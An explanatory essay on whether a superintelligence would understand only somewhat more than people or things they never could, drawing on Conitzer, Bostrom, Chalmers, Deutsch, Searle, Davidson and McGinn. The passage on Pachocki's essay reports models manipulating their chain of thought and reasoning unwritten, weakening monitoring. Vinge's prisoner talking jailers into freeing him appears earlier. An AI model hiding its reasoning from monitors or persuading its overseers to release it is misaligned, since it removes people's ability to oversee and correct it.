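# Would Superintelligence Understand Only Somewhat More Than People Can, or Things People Never Could?

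## The question and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that is better than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Most writing on the subject is about when such a system might arrive and whether it would be safe, rather than how much more it would understand than people do. Its knowledge might be like a great expert's, which a gifted student can acquire after enough years. Or it might include things that no person could grasp, no matter how long they studied or how carefully the system explained them. The difference affects whether people could learn from such a system, judge its advice and keep some say in what it does.

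The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes both possibilities in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* In one, the AI is to people as people are to ants. Conitzer grants that one may object to this common comparison, but he uses it because ants cannot understand what humans are doing around them and no explanation would help. He illustrates this with invented memoirs of humans who serve ants. In the other possibility, which he labels "Not much further to go", AI becomes smarter than people across the board, but not by that much. It might understand every topic as well as a very talented person could just about manage to understand one, after a lifetime of dedicated study and perhaps with help from AI. Or reaching that level might take a few generations of people working together. People would clearly be the inferior party, but with a lot of effort and help they could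 still usefully weigh in on decisions.

Many researchers in AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act as people want, work on methods that seem to need humans who can tell what the AI is doing. Conitzer suggests that they may have this milder kind of superintelligence in mind without saying so. He is not convinced that we would get this kind, and he considers two reasons for expecting it. The first is that humans may already be close to a local maximum, a peak in the space of possible minds where a design like ours cannot get much better. He finds this implausible, given how recently humans appeared. The second is that language, culture and some help from AI may let human intelligence reach ever further. He finds this more plausible, but it works only if people can learn to understand everything significant, and he does not see how anyone could be confident of that. If anything, he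 sees some evidence against it in quantum physics, which people still don't understand well intuitively a century after its initial development.

### Three claims in one picture

"Not much further to go" contains three claims: the machine's lead is small; people could close it, one topic at a time, in a lifetime or a few generations; and people could still weigh in on decisions. Neither the second nor the third claim follows from the one before it, though each seems to.

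A superintelligence's lead over people could be small and still be impossible for them to close. If a bar sits two centimetres above the highest jump any human body can manage, no training programme will get anyone over it. Thinking might have similar limits. A theory might make sense only to a mind that can keep twelve interlocking conditions in view at once, when the best human minds can manage eleven. That shortfall is slight, yet a lifetime of study might not reduce it. Pen, paper and good notation might get round the problem, as they have got round many others. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether such tools always can.

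It also doesn't follow that people who could close the gap in understanding would have a say in decisions. Imagine that a machine recommends releasing a genetically altered mosquito to stop an epidemic. Judging the plan at the machine's level requires genetics, ecology, epidemiology, and some knowledge of how the affected towns will react. Conitzer's talented student reaches that level in one topic after a lifetime. Four students could take a topic each, but they would finish forty years later, long after the decision was due. None of them would understand the whole case, and the machine would presumably have kept learning in the meantime. Even people who fully understand a plan may lack the power to stop it.

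So a person can consistently believe that the lead will be small and that human judgement will count for little. People may also keep some influence over a machine whose lead they will never close, if they can test answers that they do not understand.

### What the word covers

Modern definitions of superintelligence descend from one by the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. That inference made the paper famous, and most later arguments that AI would not stop just above the human level start from it.

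In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His wording, which became standard, counts social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creative work in science. He added that companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

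Good's "far" and Bostrom's "much" make a large lead part of the definition. To leave the size of the lead open, a definition has to drop both words and require only that the system be better than the best humans in practically every field. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the two conditions separate names in *The Singularity* (2010). AI+ is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, by any margin. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A "Not much further to go" machine would be AI+ but would never become AI++.

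Both pictures could also come true, one after the other. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the Second Thoughts blog, uses its title for the period in which AI begins to exceed people modestly at almost all economically meaningful tasks, and predicts that this period will last for years, if not decades. On this account, a small lead is a stage in AI's development, which may or may not end in systems that are to humans as humans are to mice. Conitzer's milder picture makes a stronger claim, because it concerns where AI ends up. Evidence that the first superhuman systems are only a little ahead of people would fit both views equally well.

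All these definitions place the machine somewhere above people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguishes two ways a mind could be above a human one. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human mind but much faster. His example is a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. The prisoner gets more than 2,700 years of thinking out of each of the jailers' days, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk them into opening the door. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge admits he cannot say precisely what it would be like, but he offers the comparison of a dog whose mind has been speeded up enormously. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would give it anything a person would call an insight, and he plainly expects that it would not, unless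 someone first rewired the dog.

Vinge's dog example shows that speed only multiplies what a mind can already do, and it makes a qualitative difference between minds easy to imagine. But it doesn't show that people are in the dog's position, so whether such a difference exists above the human level needs a separate argument. A dog has no writing, no mathematics and no way of teaching its grandchildren what it worked out. Those who think a superintelligence would understand only somewhat more than people can will say that a mind with these things is already past the point where the dog is stuck.

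In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later divided superintelligence into three forms, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and is best at tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things other animals cannot. The notes compare the three forms to a baker who bakes a cake faster, one who bakes more cakes and one who bakes better cakes.

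Thinking faster and adding more thinkers are differences of amount, so Vinge's weak superhumanity belongs with Bostrom's speed and collective superintelligence. Speed and numbers are not interchangeable, though. In an example from the reading-group notes, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. Thinking better is a difference of kind, and strong superhumanity and quality superintelligence fall into this group. Good's ultraintelligent machine and Chalmers's AI+ could be either, since their definitions compare results without mentioning what produces them, although Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence.

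AI++ is harder to classify as a difference of degree or of kind. Chalmers defines it by a distance along a single scale, and at one point suggests that a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred, might serve, which would make it a difference of degree. But most people would call the difference between a person and a mouse one of kind. It is unclear what a hundred times human intelligence means, and nobody has shown that it would produce a similar difference.

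### Gaps that people could and could not close

Chalmers raises a problem about scales that affects any claim that a lead in intelligence is "small" or "large". He notes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument for AI++ works, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails. Suppose the best human scores 10 on some test of ability and a machine scores 1,000, a hundred times as much. On a base-ten logarithmic scale, the same abilities score 1 and 3, and the machine's lead looks much smaller.

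Human effort is a better measure because it does not depend on a choice of scale and because it is what people would have to put in to close the gap. A *modest gap* is a lead in understanding that talented people could close, topic by topic, with a feasible amount of study, time and help. A *qualitative gap* is a lead that no feasible amount of these would close. Going by Conitzer's passage, a feasible amount is roughly a lifetime of one person's work, or the work of a few generations, with AI as a tutor. There is no exact cutoff. The gap may also be modest in one field and qualitative in another. *Intermediate Superintelligence* observes that computers beat people at multiplication by an astronomical factor and at chess by a much smaller one, and there is no reason to expect the lead in economics to match the lead in topology.

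One case fits these definitions badly. Suppose a mind works on a problem for a year, and it is human in every respect except that it runs a million times faster. It would do a million years of thinking in that time. People could often still understand the result, because a result that was very hard to find can be easy to explain, and an afternoon of study may be enough. But suppose the shortest explanation would take a person a million years to read. At 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, that is about 44 trillion words. Each page would make sense to someone who had read all the pages before it, but nobody would live long enough to finish.

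Someone interested in what the human mind can grasp in principle will say that result is within human reach, since people lack only the time, but someone who has to act on it next year will say it isn't. A definition based on feasible effort agrees with the second answer, so it counts the million-year explanation as a qualitative gap, even though the machine's whole advantage is speed, which is a difference of amount. This is an awkward use of the word "qualitative", but the alternative is worse because it would class a lead that nobody could ever close as modest. Still, an explanation that is too long for people is a different obstacle from one that uses concepts they cannot form, and an argument that people can overcome one of these obstacles may not apply to the other.

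A million people could read the 44 trillion words in a year if each took a millionth of them. Between them, they would then know everything in a telephone directory of that length. But if the text were a single argument in which later parts depend on earlier ones, each person would have only a fragment, and it is not obvious that anyone, or even the group, would understand why the conclusion holds.

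### Finding, following and checking

"Understanding a result" can mean finding it, following it or checking it. Suppose a car keeps stalling on cold mornings, and an experienced mechanic works out that a cracked hose is letting extra air into the engine. The mechanic is *finding*, which means discovering the answer. The car's owner would never have discovered it, but once the mechanic shows her the hose, she sees within five minutes why a leak there would stall a cold engine. She is *following*, which means understanding why the answer holds once somebody has taught it. After the repair, her neighbour borrows the car for a week of hard frosts, and it starts every time. He is *checking*, which means confirming that the answer holds without understanding why.

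The neighbour has checked the repair without following how it works. The owner follows how it works but won't have checked it until the frosts come, and a clear explanation can be wrong. A check can also mislead if the week is mild.

A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at finding. This is true in both of Conitzer's pictures, but they differ on whether people could follow what it finds. If the gap is modest, people can follow its findings given enough time and teaching, whereas in the ant picture there is a great deal they cannot follow at all. People may still be able to check the findings in either case, which is why checking matters so much to anyone who doubts that people will be able to follow them.

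These distinctions also help with Conitzer's example of quantum physics. People found the theory, experimenters check its predictions, and students learn to calculate with it in a few years. Conitzer thinks people still lack a good intuitive grasp of it. Physicists follow the theory well if following means being able to derive its predictions and explain each step, but perhaps nobody follows it yet if that requires a picture of the world in which the theory seems natural. The example is therefore weaker evidence for a hard limit than it first appears, though it suggests that people can follow a theory to different degrees.

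### The machine's knowledge and the machine's workings

People might also have very little idea how a superintelligence reaches its conclusions, even if they understand everything it tells them about the world.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, raises this worry in his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). He writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers use enormous computing power to repeat a fairly simple optimisation step a vast number of times, and the result is a very complex system that nobody laid out in advance. Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in the brain, but the system's overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". He adds that as AI passes people on more and more measures, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is. Even the people who build a system may therefore not know how large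 the gap is between its abilities and ours.

OpenAI has mainly relied here on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company tries not to train on the content of that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this method is getting less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any down. He thinks these problems may be solvable and hopes that monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity will help.

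Opaque workings are not in themselves evidence of a qualitative gap. Nobody can fully describe what goes on in a colleague's brain, yet people follow their colleagues' arguments every day. An image classifier may consist of numbers that no one can interpret, even though all it does is identify pictures of cats. Conversely, a programmer can understand every line of a short program that works through millions of cases of a mathematical problem and still have no idea why the answer came out as it did. So Pachocki's essay gives good reason to worry about whether people can know what an AI system is doing, but much less reason to think that its discoveries would be beyond human understanding.

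The two failures make each other worse. The car owner who cannot follow the mechanic can still ask whether the mechanic is honest and usually right. People who cannot follow a machine's conclusions will want to ask the same about the machine, but that is much harder to answer if they also cannot understand how it works.

Pachocki also notes that an AI system can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it doesn't surpass them at everything. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary on *An Alien Mind*, goes further and argues that a system need not be better at everything to make itself better at everything. Conitzer similarly describes AI with "special abilities", vastly superior in some respects and perhaps inferior in others. Such systems may well matter sooner than superintelligence, but they fall outside the definition, and we can infer little from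 their lead in their strong fields about what a mind superior in all fields would understand.

### Human brains roughly as they are

How far people could catch up depends on who counts as people. If brain implants or genetic engineering could give a person the machine's powers, that person could presumably understand whatever the machine understands, and the question would be pointless. Conitzer rules this out with what he calls the "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption, under which humans stay physically roughly as they are today. Their knowledge, culture and tools may keep developing, and they may talk to AI much as they already do. Under this *no-enhancement assumption*, the question is what brains like ours could come to understand with the best teachers, instruments and institutions.

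Conitzer's line is a stipulation, and some of the writers discussed above would not have drawn it. Vinge devotes a good part of his essay to what he calls intelligence amplification, and the projects he lists fall on both sides of the line. Conitzer's line allows software that helps a team of people think together. It also allows pairing a person who has a PhD with a good computer workstation, a combination that Vinge guessed in 1993 could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. It excludes wiring a developing brain to a computer, which Vinge proposed trying in animal embryos. Chalmers counts brains with implants as artificial systems, and "technologically extended minds" too, so a person who relied heavily enough on outside devices might qualify as AI+.

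Conitzer concedes that it may not always be clear whether AI has enhanced a person or merely helped. For example, a student might work through a machine's proof with an AI tutor that answers every question, supplies every missing step and warns her before every mistake. If she then says that she understands the proof, she may be right, or the understanding may be mostly in the tutor. A reasonable test is whether she can, without the tutor, explain the proof to somebody else and say what would go wrong if one of its assumptions were false.

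## Universality: the argument that people can understand anything that can be understood

One argument for the modest gap applies however AI turns out. The physicist David Deutsch holds that human minds, given time and external aids such as paper and computers, can understand anything that can be understood. If this claim, called *universality*, is true, no explanation that a machine could give is permanently beyond people.

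Deutsch argues for universality in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), partly in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers, in a passage reproduced in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, that if we lack speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that no tool could supply, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch uses similar reasoning to reject the worry that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can think about anything people can) might be to us as we are to insects.

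Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain or an AI system, as accurately as anyone likes.
2. A human brain with enough external memory is a universal computer.
3. Explaining is universal too. A mind that can create and criticise explanations at all can in principle reach every explanation, and human minds can do this.
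4. So a machine can surpass people only in speed and memory, and technology can equalise both.

Deutsch does not claim to have proved the conclusion. In *The Deutsch Files III*, an interview with Naval (2024), he says he has proved a result about computation and physics, assuming quantum theory is true. He adds that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it.

### What makes a computer universal

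In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a long paper tape divided into squares. Each square is blank or holds a symbol. The machine reads one square at a time, and a short list of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves, and when it stops.

For example, two rules are enough to add one to a binary number. The machine starts at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it changes the digit to 0 and moves one square left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, it changes the last two digits to 0 and the second digit to 1. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve.

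Turing showed that a single machine can do the job of any other, even though different jobs need different rules. Its own rules never change, but they let it read a description of another machine from the tape, find the rule that machine would apply next, and carry it out. It may be far slower than the machine it copies, but it gets the same answers. A computer that can do this is called universal. The chip in Deutsch's washing machine is universal, as he points out in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker. Manufacturers found it cheaper to program a general-purpose chip than to build circuits that could only run washing machines.

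A universal machine also needs as much tape and time as the job requires. Real computers eventually run out of both, so they only approximate a universal machine, though usually well. To do better they need only more memory and time, not a better kind of machinery. Quantum computers can solve certain problems much faster than ordinary ones, but they compute the same functions, and physicists know of no device that can compute any others.

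### Physics and brains

The claim that a universal computer can simulate any physical object has the firmest support, since Deutsch derived a version of it from quantum theory in 1985. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's site, he calls the universality of computation a deep property of the laws of physics. The result is still conditional on quantum theory, which Deutsch himself expects a better theory to replace. But if the claim turned out to be false, that would not obviously show that a superintelligence could understand things people never could. If brains used some process that no computer can imitate, people would have the advantage. The universality of human understanding would be in doubt only if a machine could use such a process and brains could not.

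It is also hard to deny that a person with pencil and paper can act as a universal computer. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk doing sums, and anyone who can follow the two rules above can follow a longer list. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that a universal machine needs infinite memory, which nobody has. Another replies that people can make more memory as they need it. That seems a fair answer, because a laptop counts as a general-purpose computer even though its disk is finite.

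The difficulty is that many things are universal in this sense. One example is a row of lights that updates at each tick of a clock. An unlit light comes on if its right-hand neighbour is lit, a lit light goes off if both its neighbours are lit, and all other lights stay as they are. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that this system, known as Rule 110, is universal, so with the right starting pattern and a long enough row, it can run any program that a supercomputer can. Nobody has shown that an ant's nervous system is universal, but it would not be surprising, since two rules about lights are enough. Even if it were, ants would still not understand what the people around them are doing.

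Defenders of universality reply that the ant may have suitable hardware but lacks the software. An ant can't learn to work a Turing machine, but a person can in an afternoon, and a person invented it. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron.

This answers the ant comparison, but it implies that people's ability to understand doesn't come from their brains' power to compute anything. If Deutsch is right, ape brains have that power too, but apes still can't understand what people can. The argument therefore depends on the claim that human software is universal at explaining. Otherwise, some other program might surpass ours as ours surpasses the ape's.

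### Running a program without understanding it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols in the book, follows the instructions, and passes back other symbols, which are fluent answers. He is running a program for conversing in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Philosophers still dispute that conclusion, but few think the man himself understands Chinese. A critic of universality needs only this narrower point to argue that being able to follow any program doesn't guarantee that a person can understand what the program does.

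Suppose the rulebook contained a superintelligence's program instead. A clerk could in principle work through it by hand and write out the machine's explanation of some new physics, one symbol at a time. The clerk would have done every computation the machine did without learning any physics.

The best-known reply to Searle is that the whole system, meaning the man, the rulebook and the paper together, understands Chinese. This reply does not help Deutsch, because the question was what the person could understand. *The Beginning of Infinity* quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. A participant in the online discussion observes that Einstein's notes worked as a memory aid. The important results ended up back in his head, where he could reason further with them, which never happens with what is on the clerk's pages. The same participant imagines trying to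 explain to his kindergarten self what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for the physics of semiconductors. The child could have learned to perform every symbol manipulation involved, but he would have had no idea why he was performing any of them, and if he had forgotten one he could not have worked it out again.

In the same discussion, a defender of Deutsch replies that this criticism doesn't apply to his argument. *The Beginning of Infinity* treats explaining as a separate kind of universality, and even allows that there may be other levels between an AI and a universal explainer. Deutsch would hardly need to say so if he thought that being able to compute anything was the same as being able to explain anything. That is a reasonable reading of the book, but the critic points out that if the two abilities are different, Turing's result no longer gives us a reason to believe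 that people can explain everything.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that all thinking is computation and that a universal computer can emulate any other, and he concludes directly that human brains can think anything that AGIs can. Perhaps he means that the brain itself would run the machine's program, as it runs our own thoughts, without the person consciously following rules. The thoughts would then take place in a human brain, but it is doubtful whose thoughts they would be. If somebody rewired an ape's brain to run a human mind, the resulting person might well understand quantum theory, but we would not normally say that the ape had learned it.

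### Whether explaining is universal

Another of Deutsch's reasons for thinking that people can reach every explanation is a comparison with biological evolution, which he makes in Naval's interview. Evolution moves in small steps, and the animal has to survive each one. So it could turn limbs into wings gradually, but he thinks it could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids. An aeronautical engineer can go straight to a new kind of tailplane, or think of paper wings while driving to work and dismiss the idea before arriving. Deutsch says that universality means this ability to "get to any idea" and judge whether it is any good. The comparison shows that human thought can reach ideas that evolution cannot, but not that it can reach every idea.

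His main reason, which he also gave Rees, is that a realm only superhumans could explain is no better than a myth. But if a machine can explain a world that people cannot, that world does have an explanation. Being explicable is the same as being explicable to us only if universality is true, so this part of the argument seems to assume what it sets out to prove.

Deutsch makes the point better in his interview with Patel, where he says that anyone who claims something is impossible owes us an explanation of why. Mathematicians have proved that some propositions are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle them, rather than just remarking that it would be hubris to think we could decide everything. He adds that even if a law of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists could still write it down as *f*(*x*) and study its properties, so they would still understand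 the law although they couldn't make some predictions.

The universality argument is a good answer to someone who merely says that there might be things we cannot grasp, but a weaker answer to someone who proposes a mechanism. People cannot wipe their brains, so they may be stuck with whatever is built in, such as the innate grammar proposed by the linguist Noam Chomsky or the basic categories of thought proposed by the philosopher Immanuel Kant. These built-in structures could produce what philosophers call cognitive closure, in which a mind cannot form the concepts it would need to grasp some truth. People would find this hard to notice in themselves, because they cannot list the thoughts they are unable to have. At most, they would observe that some subjects remain confusing.

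Another problem is that a universal computer can run any program you give it, while an explainer has to come up with the explanation. You can play any piano piece on a piano, but that does not mean every pianist could have composed it. Deutsch accepts something close to this when he tells Pinker that a universal machine could speak any language or solve any problem in physics only if somebody first created the knowledge to program it.

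Deutsch believes that learning is always a creative act by the learner. On his view, a student guesses at what the teacher means, notices where the guess fails, and tries again, rather than receiving the explanation ready-made. If he is right, a limit on the explanations that people can create would also limit the ones they can follow. He therefore can't dismiss such a limit by saying that a superintelligence would find the explanations and people would only have to follow them.

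A number system can seem universal and still leave numbers out. Tally marks soon become unmanageable for large numbers. The ten digits with place value can express any whole number, which must have seemed complete, but they cannot express a half without fractions or a decimal point, and neither of those exactly expresses the square root of two. Deutsch's supporters can argue that people did make each of these extensions, as a universal explainer would. His critics can argue that each system was universal only for a certain kind of number, and that its users had no way to see what they were leaving out.

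A review of *The Beginning of Infinity* on the website Fourmilab suggests a much easier way for people to explain everything: they might build tools for the purpose, including our own "intellectually transcendent descendents". That may happen, but if machines smarter than us count as our tools, then universality would be true even if no human understood anything the machines had discovered.

### Who is universal

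If being a universal explainer is all or nothing, there must be a point at which a mind becomes one, and critics ask where it is. Suppose a brilliant physicist with unlimited time and paper could understand anything. Critics ask whether a person with an IQ of 80 could too, and if not, whether someone with an IQ of 90 or 100 could. About one person in eleven scores below 80. Wherever defenders put the threshold, they have to explain why scoring ten points lower would make some truths impossible to understand, while scoring ten points higher would only save time. They could say that there is no sharp threshold and that people are universal to different degrees, but then a machine might be universal to a greater degree than any person.

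Patel raises a similar objection with Deutsch, citing a survey of adult literacy in the United States. He says that between 21 and 24 percent of those surveyed were at the lowest level, where people cannot do things like add up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether people at that level could explain quantum computing.

Deutsch thinks that even people who cannot read a driving licence could learn quantum computing. Brain damage does stop some people, but he thinks a difficulty that affects nearly a quarter of the population must be caused by software. He compares it to learning a language. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of it, but will never want it enough to do the work. When Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never expected or wanted to speak. On this view, someone who cannot read a driving licence is living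 in a different culture, and would have to learn a great deal of ours before starting on quantum computing.

Patel objects, citing studies of identical twins who grew up in different families, whose IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replies that we can't infer the mechanism from a correlation, and that adults may treat children differently because of some trait that no researcher has thought to measure. In Walker's dialogue, Pinker defends the twin research but explains that heritability is about differences between the people in a particular sample and can't explain how any one person came to have a new idea. So even a high heritability figure would leave open whether someone with a low score could eventually understand what a high scorer does.

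Deutsch's hypothesis could be true, but he gives little direct evidence for it, and it has to explain why many people who worked hard at mathematics still got stuck. For the gap between a superintelligence's understanding and ours to be modest, the hypothesis needs to hold only for talented people. But limiting it to them doesn't remove the objection. People's ability to follow a difficult explanation appears to vary by degrees, with no visible point at which it becomes complete. It would be a strange coincidence if that point fell just below the most talented humans.

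### What "in principle" leaves out

Even if every premise is true and people differ from machines only in speed and memory, the difference in speed could put some conclusions out of a person's reach in practice. If a machine reaches a conclusion in 10<sup>15</sup> steps (a million billion), a computer that does a billion steps a second would take less than twelve days. A person doing one step a second would take about 32 million years, working nonstop.

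Limited memory has a similar effect, even with unlimited paper. Say a machine has drawn up 100,000 rules for running a power grid, and an engineer wants to be sure that no two conflict. She can only compare the rules she has in mind at the moment, and there are about five billion pairs. At one pair a minute, eight hours a day, she would need more than 28,000 years. A computer could compare them for her and might report no conflicts, but she would then have checked the rules without understanding why they fit together.

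Deutsch's supporters can reasonably reply that understanding rarely requires going through every step. Adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to 10<sup>15</sup>, at one a second, would also take 32 million years. But the first and last numbers add up to 10<sup>15</sup> + 1, as do the second and second-last, and so on inwards. There are half of 10<sup>15</sup> such pairs, so one multiplication gives the total. A schoolchild can follow this in a few minutes and will know why the answer is right, which someone who added up all the numbers might not.

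So whether people could understand what a superintelligence understood depends largely on whether it has a short explanation. Many discoveries do, and a good teacher can often find a shorter one. But the universality of computers doesn't guarantee that a short explanation exists, and nobody has found one for some existing results, such as computer-generated tables of chess endgames.

Deutsch's other answer is that technology can equalise speed and memory. He tells Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to think just as fast. The technology he discusses includes brain add-ons as well as ordinary equipment like notebooks and laptops. The no-enhancement assumption rules out the add-ons, and an ordinary laptop doesn't make its owner think faster. A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* concedes that if someone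 slowly extended his brain with better hardware, his future self might come to understand anything, but he doubts that this future self could come back and explain it to him as he is now.

Deutsch's own history of humanity also shows that people may make little use of an ability they have in principle. He believes that hundreds of thousands of years ago our ancestors could already think as we do, but that a typical generation invented nothing because its culture had trained everyone out of wanting to. If he is right, whole populations of universal explainers lived and died without explaining much, and what they were capable of learning was a poor predictor of what they learned.

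For these reasons, a common middle position in online arguments about universality is that general intelligence is all or nothing, but a superintelligence would still be far beyond us. Its supporters describe general intelligence as the ability to build a mental model of any structure, pack it into abstractions small enough to remember, and then solve problems inside it. Either a mind can do this or it can't, and humans can. But one mind might still have a much larger working memory than another, think much faster, forget less, and be free of biases and boredom. On this view, the comparison with ants is wrong about the mechanism but roughly right about the difference in power. Even a lead in knowledge can create a large gap in understanding. A medieval lord would not have understood the gunpowder brought to his castle, even though he had the same kind of brain as the engineer who brought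 it.

Other defenders of universality expect a superintelligence to be more like a very clever person with a faster mind and a better memory. They point out that many problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra speed helps little. Even so, some of them admit that a machine that could follow very many lines of thought at once would have an advantage they might call qualitative. The two groups agree about what people could understand in principle but disagree about how much speed and memory would matter.

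The middle position seems the most reasonable for anyone who accepts Deutsch's premises. An explanation that takes 32 million years to work through leaves a qualitative gap even if each step is easy, just as the 44-trillion-word explanation does.

### Davidson on minds that nobody could interpret

The philosopher Donald Davidson used an argument about translation, rather than computers, to doubt that a mind could be wholly beyond us. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he considers speakers whose concepts might be so unlike ours that we could translate nothing they said. He argues that many of their sentences would have to be true for them to have a view of the world at all. But we can make sense of a sentence being true in a foreign language only by saying, in our own words, what would make it true, and that is already a translation. So nothing could convince us that certain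 noises were a language and also that no part of it could be translated.

Davidson then turns to speakers whom we can translate only in part. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they are right about most things, such as whether it is raining. We can't identify a disagreement without that assumption. When a sentence makes no sense to us, it is often unclear whether the speakers have a different concept or just a different belief.

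If Davidson is right, it is hard to make sense of a superintelligence whose every thought is alien to us, because we would have no reason to call its output thought rather than noise. One could object that its actions might give us a reason. If a machine printed only gibberish but built bridges that never fell down, most people would conclude that it knew something about bridges. Davidson could answer that they would be interpreting the machine by crediting it with beliefs about loads and steel.

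But a qualitative gap does not require every thought to be alien. A machine could speak perfect English, agree with us about whether it is raining, and still have a few important ideas that it could never get across to us. The child in kindergarten shared a language with his older self and agreed with him about nearly everything either of them could see, but he could not have followed the semiconductor physics, and would never have been able to without growing up.

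## Cognitive closure: the argument that some truths lie outside human reach

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel considers people who have a permanent mental age of nine and cannot learn the general theory of relativity. He asks us to imagine a whole species like this, in a world where people like us had never existed. Its members know plenty about the world and have a language that we could translate into part of ours. Relativity would still be true, although nobody could understand it. If one of them wondered whether there were truths that none of them could ever grasp, the right answer would be yes. Nagel thinks our own position is probably similar.

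The example shows that the idea of truths beyond a species' reach makes sense, but not that any truths are beyond ours, since we can say what the nine-year-olds are missing only because we know it ourselves.

### Four versions of the claim

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the standard definition of cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind M is closed to a property P exactly when "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P", and closed to a theory exactly when those procedures cannot extend to an understanding of it. A monkey may be able to grasp something that a rat cannot, and people can grasp the property of being an electron, which monkeys presumably cannot. Because the definition concerns concepts, slowness or forgetfulness alone does not make a mind closed to anything.

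The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) had already discussed a similar thesis in *The Modularity of Mind*, under the name *epistemic boundedness*. It holds that "endogenously determined constraints" limit which problems people can solve, and hence what we can know. These constraints come from the mind's own structure, not from external limits such as our distance from other galaxies. Fodor thought any finite mind has such constraints. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) quotes his conclusion that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think".

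Chomsky distinguishes "problems, which fall within our cognitive capacities, and mysteries, which do not", in a passage from *What Kind of Creatures Are We?* that the philosopher Pierre Jacob quotes in a review. Chomsky's original distinction, from the 1970s, was looser. He called a question a problem if it seemed within reach of existing ideas and a mystery if it remained as obscure as when it was first asked, and he admitted that sorting them was partly a matter of judgement. A mystery in this older sense can turn out to be a problem, as the question of why children resemble their parents did after two thousand years.

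Nagel, Fodor and Chomsky mostly argue that some truths are beyond us. McGinn also tries to identify one, the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain is responsible, and then considers each way we might form a concept of that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Perception shows us the brain, but only as something laid out in space, and he thinks no spatial arrangement we could see there would explain why anyone feels anything. The remaining way is inference, which is how we formed the concept of molecules. But to explain what we observe in a brain, we need only further physical properties, so we would never infer the property that explains consciousness.

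McGinn suspects that the missing theory is simpler than much of what we already know, but that the way we think leads us away from it. The weakest part of his argument is probably the step about inference, which treats the data as purely physical. A scientist can also use what people report about their experiences, and studying those reports alongside the physical data might be productive.

### From limited minds to unreachable truths

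The general argument for closure usually starts from biology:

1. The human mind is a product of evolution, like any other organ.
2. Any such organ has a particular structure, which suits it to some tasks and unfits it for others.
3. So there are concepts that the human mind cannot form.
4. Understanding some truths about the world requires some of those concepts.
5. So there are truths that people cannot understand.

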